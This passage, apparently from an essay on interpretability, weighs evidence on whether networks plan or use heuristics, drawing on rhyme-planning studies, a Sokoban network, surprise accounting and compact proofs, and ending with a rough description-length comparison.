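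Other results are less favourable. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, edited Qwen-3 models' features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. In the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters), this changed the rhyme at the end of the second line. They then gave the unedited model the words that the edited model had written before its new rhyme. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had apparently done little to prepare for the new one.

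Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations, the rhyme changed only in Gemma-3-27B, where five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect. All the other models relied on the word they had to rhyme with when writing the second line. This may explain why the edits to Qwen3 worked. If they changed how the model represented that word, a simple rule such as "rhyme with that word" would produce the new ending without any plan.

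Whether a study finds planning can also depend on its method. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduces in open models a planning site first found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that sparse features and attention revealed the planning, but edits to a model's overall activations did not, even though the same kind of edit worked for remembered facts.

None of this is yet search in the narrow sense, because a model can choose a rhyme in advance without comparing it with others. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests something closer to search by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through branching graphs. They solved most problems that required planning three steps ahead, apparently by working backwards. On deeper or more heavily branching graphs, their accuracy soon fell to about chance.

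### Search made of heuristics

The Sokoban results suggest that both descriptions may be true. The rule "if the square to the left is marked 'push right', mark this square 'push right' too" is a heuristic, since it involves no comparison. Applying this rule and a few others thousands of times amounts to a search. On this view, "search" and "heuristics" describe one network at two levels, just as "it sorts the list" and "it swaps neighbouring items" can describe one program.

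Textbook search algorithms also contain heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that such algorithms need: a representation of states, a model of which states an action can lead to, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing a plan at the end. A chess program that follows a rule of thumb, such as examining captures before quiet moves, still counts as searching.

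This view risks making the higher-level description too easy to apply. Any collection of rules has some overall effect, and we could always name a search that would have the same effect. For example, we could say that the neurons that add 47 and 38 search for a number that satisfies two conditions. A reasonable reply is that the higher-level description is justified only if it makes the account shorter or predicts new cases.

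The Sokoban network passes this test in part. The search account implied that removing the negative signal at a wall would stop the network from abandoning a dead end, and removing the signal had that effect. Knowing the kernels also helped Taufeeque and colleagues repair a failure. The network can solve zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, but activation fades along the longer routes of larger levels. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, its plan on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop.

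But the most surprising prediction, that the network would take a route of 13 squares over one of 7, came from the details of how routes grow. Someone who knew only that the network searches would expect it to take the shorter route. To make the correct prediction, a description has to specify the search's rather unusual way of scoring routes, which takes more bits than "it searches".

### Counting the surprise that remains

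Judging whether a higher level shortens the account requires a way to score explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes one. It starts with a fact about a network that would be surprising if it were a coincidence, such as its always giving the right answer. The total surprise is

surprise at the explanation + surprise at the fact once we have the explanation.

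A good explanation makes this total small. An earlier paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), gives a rough formula for the quality of an explanation π of a fact φ:

log E(φ, π) − |π|,

where E(φ, π) is how probable the fact seems in the light of the explanation and |π| is the explanation's length. The paper admits that length is only a crude stand-in, because some steps of an explanation are more surprising than others. Checking every case one by one counts as a valid explanation on this view, but a bad one because of its length.

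Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it concerns why a mechanism produces its outputs rather than how briefly they can be described. For example, a small logical circuit might output TRUE on all 256 of its possible inputs. The shortest description of the outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why this particular circuit never outputs FALSE. If each output were a coin toss, the result would carry 256 bits of surprise. In a worked example, an argument that uses the structure of the gates reduces the total to 23 bits.

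The method could therefore separate two networks that make the same moves. Suppose both find the best move in all 9,999 cells of the 100 × 100 maze. With four possible moves per cell, that is about 20,000 bits of surprise. One network compares routes, and an argument of perhaps 3,000 bits is enough to show from its weights why the comparison gives the best move in every cell. The other stores a table. Nothing in its weights connects one entry with the next, so the argument has to cover the entries one at a time and saves almost no bits. Describing this network as searching doesn't shorten the argument, because the description isn't true of its weights.

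Nobody has applied surprise accounting to a planning network. The method's score also depends on what we would have expected by chance, just as a description length depends on the coding language. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, researchers in the wider programme currently aim for something easier to check, namely predictions about a network's outputs that are at least as accurate as those from running it on a sample of inputs.

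### Proofs as a test of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of K numbers. They used explanations of how these networks work to write programs that take a network's weights and prove a lower bound on its accuracy. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the bound is tight if the explanation is accurate, and the proof needs little computation if the explanation is simple.

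Suppose that K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. One way to prove how accurate the network is would be to run it on all 64^4 inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. Someone who knows that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it can prove a bound on the accuracy with much less work. It may be enough to compare the numbers two at a time, which takes 64^2 = 4,096 comparisons, and to show that the attention left over for smaller numbers is too weak to change the answer. This bound is looser because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything left unchecked.

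Gross and colleagues compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding, and found that more understanding led to shorter proofs and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. However, they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, mainly because the weights contained many small, unstructured errors. A proof has to allow for all of these errors adding up in the worst direction, although in practice they mostly cancel. Parameter decomposition has the same difficulty with small contributions from inactive parts. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for the typical case, which ARC's explanations are meant to provide.

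In principle, a proof could be used to distinguish a general procedure from a table. If a network can find its way through any maze of a certain size, a proof based on how it searches could cover all the mazes at once, while a proof that treats the network as a list of responses must check each maze separately. In practice, finding the largest of K numbers is a very simple task, and the networks that did it had only attention layers. The Sokoban network has hundreds of thousands of weights in its recurrent layers alone.

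### A bit count for the Sokoban network

The published details let us roughly estimate the length of a description of the Sokoban network. Each of its three layers has four sets of kernels, and each set takes input from three sources of 32 channels each and produces 32 channels. Ignoring some minor connections, that makes 36,864 kernels of nine weights, or 331,776 weights. At 8 bits per weight, the description would take about 2.65 million bits.

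The search account needs a map from the channels to its own terms. About 27 labels cover the combinations of group, direction and time range. Each channel is also shifted by up to two squares along each axis, which gives 25 possible shifts. A label and a shift together take about 9.4 bits, so 96 channels take about 900 bits. The idealised algorithm has 24 kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards, 8 of them straight and 16 with a turn. Another 16 weights make the directions compete.

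| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| Labels and shifts for 96 channels | 900 |
| Idealised kernels for extending and choosing routes | 1,900 |
| The actual recurrent weights | 2,650,000 |

The kernels that start and stop routes and pick the next move might add a few thousand bits, which is still tiny compared with the weights. The map only specifies which channel to read and how far to shift it, so it is too simple to do the search itself. This makes it much more trustworthy than maps powerful enough to match any network to any algorithm.

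But the actual kernels only resemble the idealised ones, and the table omits the differences. Nobody has reported how many bits it would take to describe these differences or how many of them matter. If knowing the idealised kernels saved only 1 bit in 8, a full description of the weights would still take 2.3 million bits. Nor has anyone reported replacing the network's kernels with the idealised ones, which would show how many of its moves they reproduce.

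Suppose we only want to describe the network's moves. If an account predicts a share p of the moves wrongly, correcting it takes about

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) + p log2 3

bits per move, where the last term says which of the other three moves the network made. Imagine a search program of 5,000 bits that gets 10% of the moves wrong and a set of heuristics of 10,000 bits that gets 8% wrong. For 50,000 moves, the totals are 36,375 bits for the search and 36,449 for the heuristics, which is practically a tie. For 500,000 moves, they are about 319,000 and 274,000, and the heuristics win clearly. Two percentage points of accuracy can therefore matter more than thousands of bits of program, and nobody knows the error rate of either account.

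Bush and colleagues name complex learned heuristics as the alternative to planning, but nobody has written down a set of heuristics that plays Sokoban as the network does, so there is no heuristic account whose length could be measured. No published study appears to have compared the lengths, in bits, of a search account and a heuristic account of the same trained network.
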